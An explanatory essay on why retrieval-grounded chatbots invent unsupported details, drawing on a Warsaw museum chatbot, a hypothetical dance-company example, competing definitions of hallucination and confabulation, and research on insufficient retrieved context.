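# How grounded chatbots invent details when their information runs out

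## How a grounded chatbot answers a question

A grounded chatbot is meant to answer from a specified body of material, called its knowledge base, rather than from what its language model learned in training. The knowledge base might be a museum's archive or a company's policies. Some knowledge bases are very large. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service (2026) launched GOV.UK Chat, an assistant in the British government's phone app, to answer questions that people would otherwise look up in 80,000 pages of guidance. Others are narrow. The chatbot in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) helps scientists deposit protein structures in a public archive.

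A grounded chatbot can misread its material. When asked about something the material leaves out, it may also give a detail that fits perfectly but has no source. This is usually called hallucination, but confabulation is a better name for an invented detail that fills a gap and is stated as though it were known.

### What the language model does

The chatbot is built around a language model, a program that continues text. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of a word by Simon Willison's estimate. To make a chatbot, a developer gives the model a text, called the prompt, that contains instructions and the visitor's question. The model continues the prompt with the kind of text that would follow it, which is an answer. Visitors normally see only their own part of the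 prompt.

A model learns what is likely during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model is a network of simple units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. The finished weights hold grammar, style and a great many facts. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls these facts parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its training without being given a source.

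Parametric knowledge is patchy because training rewards what is common in text. *If These Walls Could Talk* (Løvlie, 2026), a study of museum chatbots, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers asked several sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you break a mirror. The answer from one of the smaller versions was that it shatters, while the largest version's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Løvlie attributes this to the internet being full of the superstition, while few people bother to write down that broken mirrors shatter. GPT-3 is long out of date, but models are still first trained to predict text.

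### Tying the model to a body of material

The simplest method is to put the material in the prompt, with an instruction to stick to it. At the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, Løvlie's student Maria Padilla Engstrøm gave a voice to a mannequin of a striking worker from the late 19th century. An opening prompt, invisible to visitors, told ChatGPT to base its answers on the museum's source materials and to make nothing up. In user tests, she often saw that it did not follow these instructions. Løvlie compares such a prompt to a nudge. A model can also take in only so much text at once, and an archive soon exceeds that limit.

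Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short, works around the length limit by searching the knowledge base for passages related to the question and putting only those into the prompt. A chatbot can also combine the two methods. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise places as much relevant text from a user's documents as it can alongside the prompt and searches for the rest.

In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Bouchard explains in *Why RAG Is Not Training Your AI* that retrieved passages are temporary context that leaves the weights alone, whereas fine-tuning can change how the model behaves from then on. This is a strong argument for retrieval when a knowledge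 base keeps changing, because an editor can replace a page in minutes without any training. The UK government said retrieval served GOV.UK Chat better than fine-tuning would because it updates its website frequently.

People who commission or write about these chatbots often describe them as "trained on our documents". They usually mean retrieval, and sometimes just a long prompt. When the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York let visitors chat with Natalie Potter, a socialite whose 1931 wedding dress was on display, Entrepreneur reported that OpenAI had trained the chatbot on her letters and on newspaper articles. The trade magazine blooloop instead described an existing OpenAI model with "bespoke instructions based on these sources", which is probably more accurate. Musketeers Tech, a software firm, says that teams asking how to train ChatGPT on their own data rarely mean retraining a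 model. That is one vendor's impression, but it fits the standard tools. For instance, OpenAI's *File search* lets a developer upload files for a model to search, which OpenAI describes as a way to "augment the models' inherent knowledge".

"Augment" is the right verb. The phrase "trained on our documents" suggests a model that has learned the documents and little else, when in fact everything it knew before is still there. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a formula that makes this visible. Slightly simplified, the probability that a retrieval system gives a certain answer is a sum over the passages in the knowledge base:

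P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, passage) × P(passage | question)

The second factor belongs to the search: how likely it is to bring up a given passage for this question. The first belongs to the language model, with all its weights, once it has the passage in its prompt. No term in the formula switches the weights off. An answer that appears in none of the passages can therefore still come out as probable, if the model's training makes it so. (Working systems often paste several passages into one prompt instead of weighing them one by one, but the same holds for them.)

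Removing parametric knowledge takes much more work. Cohen (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, did it in part by pre-training models on text in which anonymous stand-ins replaced the names of people, places and other entities. These models recalled far fewer facts unaided. They often did better than ordinary models when the prompt contained the relevant information, with relative gains of up to 20–25% where the retrieved evidence was imperfect. But a museum that builds on a ready-made model can't redo its pre-training.

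Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) write in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*. Løvlie's claim that retrieval can "ensure" that another Danish museum's chatbot answers only from curated sources is therefore too strong. Augenstein, whose group has studied the question for years, concludes that how and when models use or ignore the text they are given is still poorly understood.

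### Retrieval step by step in Warsaw

The Artistic Chatbot answered visitors' spoken questions at a Warsaw exhibition marking 15 years of the Academy of Fine Arts' media art faculty. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (Kucia, Grabek and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its month of public use in enough detail to show how the chatbot worked.

Most of the work came before the opening. The academy supplied 159 PDF files and 67 biographies of artists and staff, 226 documents in all. About 92% of the material was in Polish, but many documents also had fragments in Mandarin, English, German or French, sometimes on the same page, so the team had GPT-4o translate everything into Polish. The team concedes that this may have introduced errors into the knowledge base. Software then cut the text into 11,596 chunks of at most 5,000 characters, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 200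 characters to keep some continuity. Some documents produced a single chunk, while one produced 650.

Next, a small separate model turned each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that acts as a position on a map of meanings. Passages on similar subjects lie close together on this map. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide points out that searching by meaning can find a related passage that shares few or no keywords with the question. Somebody who asks about frocks, for example, may get a passage about costumes.

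A visitor walked up to a microphone hanging from the ceiling, said one of four trigger expressions, such as "I have a question", and waited for a greeting before asking. Software transcribed the question and turned it into an embedding too, and the search retrieved the 20 chunks nearest to it. That search is quick but rather crude, so a second model, the re-ranker, compared each of the 20 with the question more closely, and only the best three went on to the next step.

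Three chunks out of 11,596 is very little, and the model can't use the rest of the archive for that answer. But supplying more chunks doesn't always help. Augenstein reports that models are less faithful to long contexts. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who ran small models on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer), saw correct answers fall from 75% to 52% when they supplied five passages instead of three. The drop would probably be smaller with a bigger model.

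The system then put the three chunks and the question into a prompt with standing instructions. These gave the model the persona of an art curator, a manner of speaking picked at random from "normal", "academic" and "laid-back", and the place and dates of the exhibition. They also told the model to reply only in Polish and not to refer directly to the retrieved passages. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the answer, and a speech program read it aloud. The system then cleared the exchange from its memory and waited for the next trigger.

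The instruction not to mention the passages makes conversation smoother, and understandably a curator shouldn't keep talking about "the context provided". But because the chatbot stated everything with the same confidence, a listener couldn't tell which parts of a reply came from the academy's documents and which came from what the model learned in training.

### A month of questions

The exhibition ran for a month and the system logged 727 questions. Kucia and colleagues analysed them with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. It classed 142 of the questions (just under 20%) as being on the exhibition's subject and 440 of the answers (about 60%) as related to it. Nearly a third of the questions were cut off or otherwise incomplete, largely because the software treated a pause as the end of a sentence. But repairing them usually meant changing only a few characters,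 so recording errors are unlikely to explain why so many questions were off the subject.

Kucia and colleagues count the 60% as a strength because the answers stayed with the exhibition even when visitors asked about other things. This is partly fair, but with only 142 questions on the subject, at least 298 of the 440 related answers must have gone to people who had asked about something else. The search returns its three best chunks even when they match the question poorly, so the model always had exhibition material and often used it. Some of these answers may have changed the subject gracefully, while others may not have answered the question at all. The figures don't show how many did each.

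The standard for "related" also seems to have been low. The judge model scored relevance from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.66. 441 answers scored 2 or higher, almost exactly the number classed as related, so "related" probably meant any score above 1. Only 235 answers, about a third, scored 4 or 5.

A bigger problem is that a related answer can still be inaccurate, and a museum would care most about accuracy. The published analysis does not check the answers against the 226 documents. If the chatbot had credited one of the faculty's artists with a film she never made, the judge model could still have given the answer full marks because it was on the subject. Kucia and colleagues warn that a retrieval system can still produce false information, either because the documents contain errors or because the model misinterprets them. How often this happened in Warsaw is unknown.

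Users often ask grounded chatbots questions that the material doesn't cover. Four in five questions in the Warsaw log were not properly about the exhibition. Test users at the Workers Museum asked the striking mannequin about his favourite dish and whether he had any pets, natural questions that a labour archive is unlikely to answer. Anyone who builds a grounded chatbot should expect such questions, as the team behind the Protein Data Bank's help desk did. They assumed at the design stage that the knowledge base would not cover every question, and gave the chatbot instructions for that case.

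Many of these questions are easy to recognise as off-topic. A fairly simple filter could catch a question about the weather, which has nothing to do with an art faculty. A question is harder to catch when it is about a person or thing that the documents describe but asks for a detail they lack. Some of Warsaw's 142 on-topic questions may well have been like this, but Kucia and colleagues did not count how many.

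### A solo that nobody made

Suppose a dance company puts a chatbot on its website before a new production. The example is hypothetical because no documented case of a chatbot inventing choreography has come to light. (*DanceGen* (2024) presents an AI tool that invents dance on purpose, but its users are choreographers who have asked for something new.) The company's knowledge base holds a synopsis, a programme note and some notes from the costume workshop. These include one character's name, what she wears and her part in the plot, but not her steps, which the choreographer taught in the studio and nobody wrote down.

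A visitor asks a chatbot what a character dances in the second act of a production. The search works well because the question is similar to every chunk that contains the character's name. The re-ranker then selects three passages: the part of the synopsis where she returns in the second act, the costume note about her grey coat, and a paragraph on her quarrel with her brother. All three are about the right character in the right production, but none describes her dance. They go into the prompt with the question, and the model continues the text. The chatbot replies that she dances a slow solo, circling the empty stage in her grey coat and reaching repeatedly towards the door her brother left by, until the lights fade.

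The coat and the brother are in the documents, but the solo is not, and no one at the company ever made it. No part of the system has broken down. The search returned the closest passages it could find, and the model produced a very likely continuation, since many second acts contain a solo of this kind. By the Warsaw measure, the answer would count as related to the production, and a visitor who hasn't seen the piece would have no reason to doubt it.

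## Hallucination, confabulation and other unsupported answers

The answer about the solo is false, and the documents don't support it. People use "hallucination" for either fault, often without specifying which. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), which catalogues more than 140 published uses of the term, lists writers who apply it to incoherent replies, to believable falsehoods and to content missing from the input. One also includes bias.

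### Truth and support

Researchers often call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) bases its whole classification on this distinction. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) points out that an answer can have either property without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

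The dance company can illustrate all four cases. Suppose its programme note gives a running time of 90 minutes, but the company has since cut a scene. Suppose also that the choreographer trained in Rotterdam, and that the model learned this from old web interviews but none of the documents mentions it.

| | The documents support it | The documents do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "She wears a grey coat." The costume note describes the coat. | "The choreographer trained in Rotterdam." The model remembered this from training. |
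| **False** | "The performance lasts 90 minutes." The programme note is out of date. | "She dances a slow solo in the second act." Nobody made one. |

An editor can fix the running time by correcting the programme note, but changing the model would not help. For the solo, either somebody has to write down what the character dances or the chatbot has to decline the question. The Rotterdam answer happens to be right, but nobody could confirm that from the documents.

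A true answer can even contradict the source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, but the model answers 1998, which is correct and more helpful to the visitor. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) leave developers to decide whether following instructions or being right matters more in their application.

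Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want developers to make such decisions explicit. In their scheme a developer has to specify a reference world (whatever counts as true for the task), a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). A truth function T then marks each claim c in the answer to a question x as true, false or unknown:

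an answer hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one of its claims c

They illustrate this with Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The retrieved document states that Freedonia has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The claim about the capital is false, but the truth of the population claim is unknown because no document addresses it.

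If the reference world is the dance company's documents, the solo is unknown too, and an answer made entirely of unknown claims isn't a hallucination. One fix is to make the production itself the reference world, but then only someone who knows the production can grade the answers. The other is to require that the chatbot assert only what its documents support. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) adopt that rule in *HALOGEN* for tasks with a supplied text, so a fact that doesn't follow from the text counts as a hallucination even if it is correct.

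### Contradicting the source and adding to it

A claim is unsupported if the documents conflict with it, which is called "intrinsic" hallucination, or if they don't cover it, which is called "extrinsic" hallucination. These standard terms come from research on summaries.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries that four systems and the BBC's own journalists had written for 500 BBC articles. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one article mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a system called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the article, as when another system gave Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel. More than 70% of the summaries contained a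 hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those systems were primitive by today's standards, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the terms more logical definitions. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. If the source says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, then "2021" is intrinsic. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic if the source never mentions them. Later surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still use these definitions.

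Ji and colleagues present their categories as following earlier work, but their definitions differ slightly from those of Maynez and colleagues. Suppose the chatbot answers that the character quarrels with her brother in her grey coat. The documents mention both the coat and the quarrel but don't place them in the same scene. Maynez and colleagues would class this as intrinsic because it recombines material from the source, while under the definition in the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues it is extrinsic because nothing in the source contradicts it.

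Definitions of the terms have since diverged further. Bang and colleagues redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data, because people now often question a model without supplying a source. But their "intrinsic" covers everything inconsistent with the input, including claims that the input merely fails to support. Ziwei Ji, first author of the 2022 survey, also co-authored this redefinition.

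The solo is extrinsic under the older definitions but would be intrinsic under the new scheme, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) again uses "extrinsic" for unsupported additions, but doesn't propose this as a standard definition. A published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little without the definition used. The phrases "contradicts the source" and "adds to the source" are clumsier, but their meanings have so far stayed the same.

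### Labels made for retrieval

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, designed a scheme specifically for labelling hallucinations in retrieval systems. They gave six models source material and had them answer everyday questions, summarise news and describe local businesses. Annotators then marked the hallucinated words in 17,790 responses, using four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the corpus |
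|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Plainly contradicts the source | Most of the injured travelled by road, but the summary has them airlifted |
| Subtle conflict | Shifts the source's meaning | "Disparaging" trademarks become "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | Adds a detail without any basis | A restaurant that offers takeout now also delivers |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inferred or assumed detail | An "amazing happy hour" now runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

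The distinction between conflict and baseless information is useful, but the one between evident and subtle errors is weaker. Niu and colleagues treat evident errors as more severe, yet the invented happy hour is at least as likely to mislead a customer as the invented delivery service. Two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated.

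Additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering, the task closest to a museum chatbot's. The models date from 2023, so the proportions may differ for newer ones.

The annotators also flagged cases where a model took a blank field in the business data to mean "no". If the entry for outdoor seating was blank, for example, some models might say the restaurant had none. Errors of this kind made up 1,642 of the 14,289 marked passages, and 59% of those marked in GPT-4's business descriptions. The dance company's chatbot could make the same mistake by answering that the character doesn't dance in the second act. That answer has no more support than the solo, but staff would probably be slower to notice it because it sounds cautious.

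### Citations that don't support the answer

Many chatbots attach a link or a document title to each answer, and these references can also be wrong. The crudest error is citing something that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, even though they had real search results. Invented titles are easier to catch in a grounded chatbot, because a simple program can compare every cited title with the list of documents in the knowledge base.

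A citation to a real document that doesn't contain the claim is harder to catch. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors in scientific papers into nine categories. Some are simple, such as a changed number or name. Others take careful reading to find, because the source may support only half of the sentence, or the writer may present a finding about Twitter as one about all social media. This last error is a kind of strengthening, which means stating the source's content more firmly than the source does.

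Their collection of 1,453 citations can't show how common each error is, because researchers created many of the faulty ones by deliberately distorting correct ones. Human authors make such errors too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues mention a review of the medical literature that estimated a total quotation error rate of 25.4%.

A citation may be accurate even if the model didn't use the source to produce its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from what it learned in training and then append a plausible reference. If the source supports the claim, a visitor who checks it may then trust the next citation too much.

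### Confabulation in the clinic

The term "confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in amnesic patients in the late 1880s. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer distinguished two forms in 1901: a spontaneous, dream-like form and a "confabulation of embarrassment" that makes up for a gap in memory. Clinicians now usually speak of spontaneous and provoked confabulation. The provoked kind, which *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* defines as a response to a direct question, is the closer parallel to a chatbot.

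*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old patient, C, whose heavy drinking had led to severe memory loss. After about ten weeks in a London hospital, C said he had been there for two days. He also said he had worked the year before as an aircraft technician, a job he had held 30 years earlier.

C's tests included questions to which the expected reply is "I don't know". He confabulated five times on those about his own past, while the healthy controls averaged two. He confabulated only once on those about general knowledge, telling the testers that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, and the controls again averaged two. There were only two controls, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that people with intact memories sometimes confabulate too.

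Confabulations can also build on one another. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who said he had been married for four months when it had been 30 years. Asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted. He was sincere both times. A chatbot's answers can develop in much the same way. If the visitor asks who wrote the music for the solo, the chatbot may well name a composer.

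Gap-filling doesn't explain all clinical confabulation, however. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* accepts it as an explanation for some of the confabulations that come up in conversation, but not for those that patients act on. Some confabulations, like C's old job, are real memories recalled in the wrong context.

*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can also be accurate, and that its fault is the missing causal link to the past. This applies well to grounded chatbots. If the choreographer happened to have made a slow solo, the chatbot's answer would be true, but it still wouldn't have come from the documents.

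### Confabulation in AI research

AI researchers have given the word "confabulation" several incompatible meanings. AI 600-1, the 2024 risk profile for generative AI from the US standards body NIST, applies it to confidently stated false content in general, including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with something irrelevant, such as the random numbers a program uses to pick among likely tokens. This definition suits their detection method, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

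In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead define a confabulation as a confident answer that stays wrong however the tester rephrases the question or adjusts the settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because the model evidently had the knowledge. Yarin Gal worked on both papers, despite their different definitions.

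Suppose the character's real dance is a duet, and a tester asks about it ten times in different words. If the chatbot describes the same slow solo every time, Kim and colleagues would call that a confabulation, but Farquhar's group would not. The reverse is true if its answers vary between the solo and the duet. Ten different wrong dances would meet both definitions, and NIST's definition covers all three cases. *ReFACT* (2025) uses the term in another sense, for plausible text with subtle factual errors.

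None of these definitions quite fits a grounded chatbot, whose answers need support from its documents. If the documents don't mention the solo, it is still unsupported even if the chatbot repeats it ten times.

### The argument over the word

Ji and colleagues note that "hallucination" in computer vision first referred to useful invention, such as sharpening a low-resolution picture or filling in a missing part. The word came to mean an error only later.

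The usual objection to "hallucination" is that the word means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. *Confabulation* (2024) gives this as one reason why "confabulation" has become more common. The newer term is also more considerate of people with mental illness and, unlike "fabrication", doesn't suggest malice. However, Kim and colleagues mention a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

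One obvious objection to "confabulation" is that it also implies a mind. Patients who confabulate have lost some of their memories and believe what they are saying. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes their "great feeling of rightness". The dance company's chatbot, by contrast, hasn't forgotten the character's steps, because nobody ever wrote them down.

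This objection to the analogy is fair, but it is a weaker objection to the word. An observer can see that the documents have a gap, that the answer fills it with a plausible detail, and that nothing marks the detail as invented. The observer doesn't need a view on what, if anything, the model believes.

In a 2024 paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They took the word "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They object that the other two words suggest a system that normally tries to report the truth and occasionally fails. In fact, the same process produces both right and wrong answers. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) takes a similar position, on the grounds that "there is no algorithm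 for truth".

They are right about the process, but "bullshit" is a poor label for an error. If it describes everything a model writes, it applies to the grey coat as much as to the solo, so it doesn't help the company find out which answers to fix.

Indifference also sounds like an attitude, so "bullshit" seems open to the same objection as its rivals. Hicks and colleagues can reply that their "soft" bullshit requires no intention to mislead. That answers the objection, but the term then means little more than that a language model continues text. It also fits a grounded chatbot less well than a bare model. If someone changes the coat in the costume note from grey to red, the chatbot's answer will usually change too, so its answers depend on evidence when there is some.

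### Hard cases

The differences between these schemes matter most for borderline answers. (Chatbots that play a character raise further problems, because visitors expect some invention from them.)

The Rotterdam answer is unsupported but true. Niu and colleagues would still label it a hallucination, with a flag that it may be correct. In their question-answering data, 29% of the passages marked as hallucinations carried this flag. Maynez and colleagues are more lenient and accept true additions that improve a summary. The BBC's journalists, after all, often added facts that weren't in the article.

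The strict view is more convincing for a grounded chatbot. A visitor can't tell a remembered fact from an invented one, and the model's memory may be out of date, as Niu and colleagues point out. If the company wants its chatbot to offer general knowledge, the chatbot can tell visitors when it is doing so.

Inferred details are harder to classify. Maynez and colleagues exempt anything a reader could infer from the source. *RAGTruth* is inconsistent because its definition of subtle baseless information includes inferred details, while its instructions to an automatic checker exempt them.

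Whether a claim is supported depends largely on how strong the inference is. If the character quarrels with her brother, she isn't an only child. She is probably also angry with him, but calling her dance angry is a guess. One test is whether every document could be right and the claim still wrong. Applied rigidly, this test would reject a lot of harmless common sense. For example, *RAGTruth* marks "cooked onions" as an error where the recipe has only "onions", which many cooks would consider pedantic.

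Strengthening means making a claim stronger than the documents support. Suppose the synopsis says that the character "seems to" forgive her brother, and the chatbot answers that she forgives him. This isn't confabulation, because the documents cover the subject, and strictly speaking they don't contradict the answer. The claim is still unsupported, because the documents support only a weaker one. *RAGTruth*'s "subtle conflict" is probably the closest category.

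The chatbot might also answer that, according to the choreographer's notes, the character dances a slow solo. This answer makes one claim about the dance and another about the archive. The second is false because the company has no such notes, and it would be false even if the solo existed. In the scheme that Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose, this false attribution makes the answer a hallucination rather than merely unknown. It also gives an invented detail the company's authority, although staff can at least search the archive to check whether the notes exist.

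A denial can be wrong in the same way. If a chatbot has retrieved three passages and none of them describes the character dancing, it can report that, but it has no basis for saying that the archive contains nothing on the subject.

Finally, the chatbot might answer that it has no description of the dance, but that a scene like this often includes a solo. This isn't a confabulation, because the chatbot doesn't present the solo as known. Kim and colleagues wouldn't call it a hallucination either, since they reserve that word for confident errors. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it this way. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, though, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty.

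As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, the older labels classify only the text, so an invention that the reader notices and discounts gets the same label as one that the reader acts on.

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of inviting a model to express uncertainty. They asked two small models trivia questions and sorted the wrong answers. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited "I don't know" changed these figures to 4% and 32%. But the researchers counted a question as uncertain if the model never answered it correctly and expressed doubt under even one of the many variants they tried, so a visitor who asked only once would have seen a warning less often than these figures suggest.

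## When the material does not contain the answer

The dance company's search found three passages about the right character, but none contained the answer to the visitor's question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should ask whether the passages hold enough information to answer the question, not just whether they are about the subject. Passages are sufficient if a careful reader could work out a complete answer from them.

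### Relevant but not sufficient

The definition applies to a pair, made up of a question Q and the text C that the model receives with it:

(Q, C) is sufficient if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

"Plausible" only means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. A program can apply this definition while a visitor waits, because it doesn't need to know the correct answer. Passages can therefore be sufficient even when they are wrong. The company's outdated programme note is sufficient evidence on the running time, because a careful reader would answer "90 minutes" from it.

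The reader may combine facts but not invent the links between them. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born, unless the passages also say that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Contradictory or ambiguous passages are insufficient unless something else in them resolves the problem. In another of Joren and colleagues' examples, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does. This is a strict standard, since most people would assume Ali lives in France even without the sentence about the train.

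Relevance is much easier to achieve. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), two members of the same team give the example of asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what usually causes it is highly relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

A search by meaning measures relevance and, as in Warsaw, returns its closest passages even when none of them contains the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) compares it with a web cache, a store of saved pages that reports a miss when it doesn't hold the right one. The search has no such signal, and a minimum similarity score probably wouldn't provide one for the solo, because a passage that names the character and the second act is very similar to the question.

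### How passages fall short

Chen and colleagues describe three ways evidence can be insufficient, one of which is that the passages answer only part of the question. A visitor might ask who designed the character's coat and who composed her music when the documents name only the designer. The best reply would name the designer and decline to name the composer, but *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that tests in this field mostly score one answer per question.

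Passages can also stay on topic without offering any answer, as they do for the solo.

Gaps are hardest to spot when the answer is spread over several passages and one of them is missing. In Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, someone asks for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". The project documents give only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database, so a system that searches once finds only the ID. Google's system uses the ID to search again, and keeps searching until it has enough to answer. This works because the answer exists somewhere in the material. When it doesn't, more searching won't find it, so the system also needs a rule for when to give up.

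*SURE-RAG* (2026) also counts unresolved contradictions between passages as insufficient evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests passages that contain a plausible but wrong answer. This is a different problem because such evidence looks sufficient and meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency.

### What the models of 2024 did

To study the effect of insufficient evidence on a large scale, Joren and colleagues needed a program that could recognise it. They labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, choosing difficult ones in which the passage often mentioned the person or thing in the question without answering it. They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the same pairs. They prompted it to write out the smaller questions a reader would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the original question, and to answer them one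 by one before giving a verdict. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 87% without it. A crude check for whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text reached 81%, but a working chatbot can't use that check because it doesn't have the correct answer.

Joren and colleagues also had five models answer the 115 questions. Human labelers judged the passages sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

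| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

With so few questions, a single answer moves these figures by about two percentage points, so the ranking isn't very reliable. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on only 3% of the questions when the passages were sufficient and on more than a third when they weren't. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures don't describe current ones. The distinction between the two kinds of error is still useful, because a better search can help with missing passages but not with a model that misreads the ones it has.

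The team then used its automatic rater on larger public test sets, including MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. The rater classed 55.4% of the MuSiQue cases as insufficient, although they came from the part of the set labelled answerable. Some of these verdicts may be wrong, but a 7% error rate is unlikely to explain so large a share. Researchers who blamed models for failing such questions may sometimes have been using questions that could not be answered from the material provided.

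On these larger sets, models given insufficient passages gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Rashtchian and Juan report the most dramatic result for Gemma, one of Google's smaller models. It gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Related but inadequate material seems to have made it much less likely to abstain.

Chen and colleagues repeat that figure without mentioning that it comes from a single model, and on the 115 hand-labelled questions Gemma's rate with insufficient passages was only 34.6%. The comparison probably isn't like for like either, because the paper's charts show results without passages for a whole test set, but results with insufficient passages only for the questions where the search didn't find enough information. Those questions may well be harder.

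Models also declined fewer questions overall when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. But Gemini's 100% comes from a set of questions about changing facts, 77.4% of which had passages sufficient to answer them, so most of its drop in abstention was desirable.

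The larger models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions in the public test sets for which they lacked sufficient evidence. Some questions needed only a yes or no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In other cases, the model filled in a missing fact from what it had learned in training. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses, but the model had to recall the sitcom's cast.

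Joren and colleagues treat these answers as successes and warn against abstaining whenever the evidence falls short. That makes sense for a general assistant, but when a grounded chatbot answers from memory, it makes an unsupported claim even if the answer is true. Memory would also help much less with a dance company's unpublished production than with an American sitcom.

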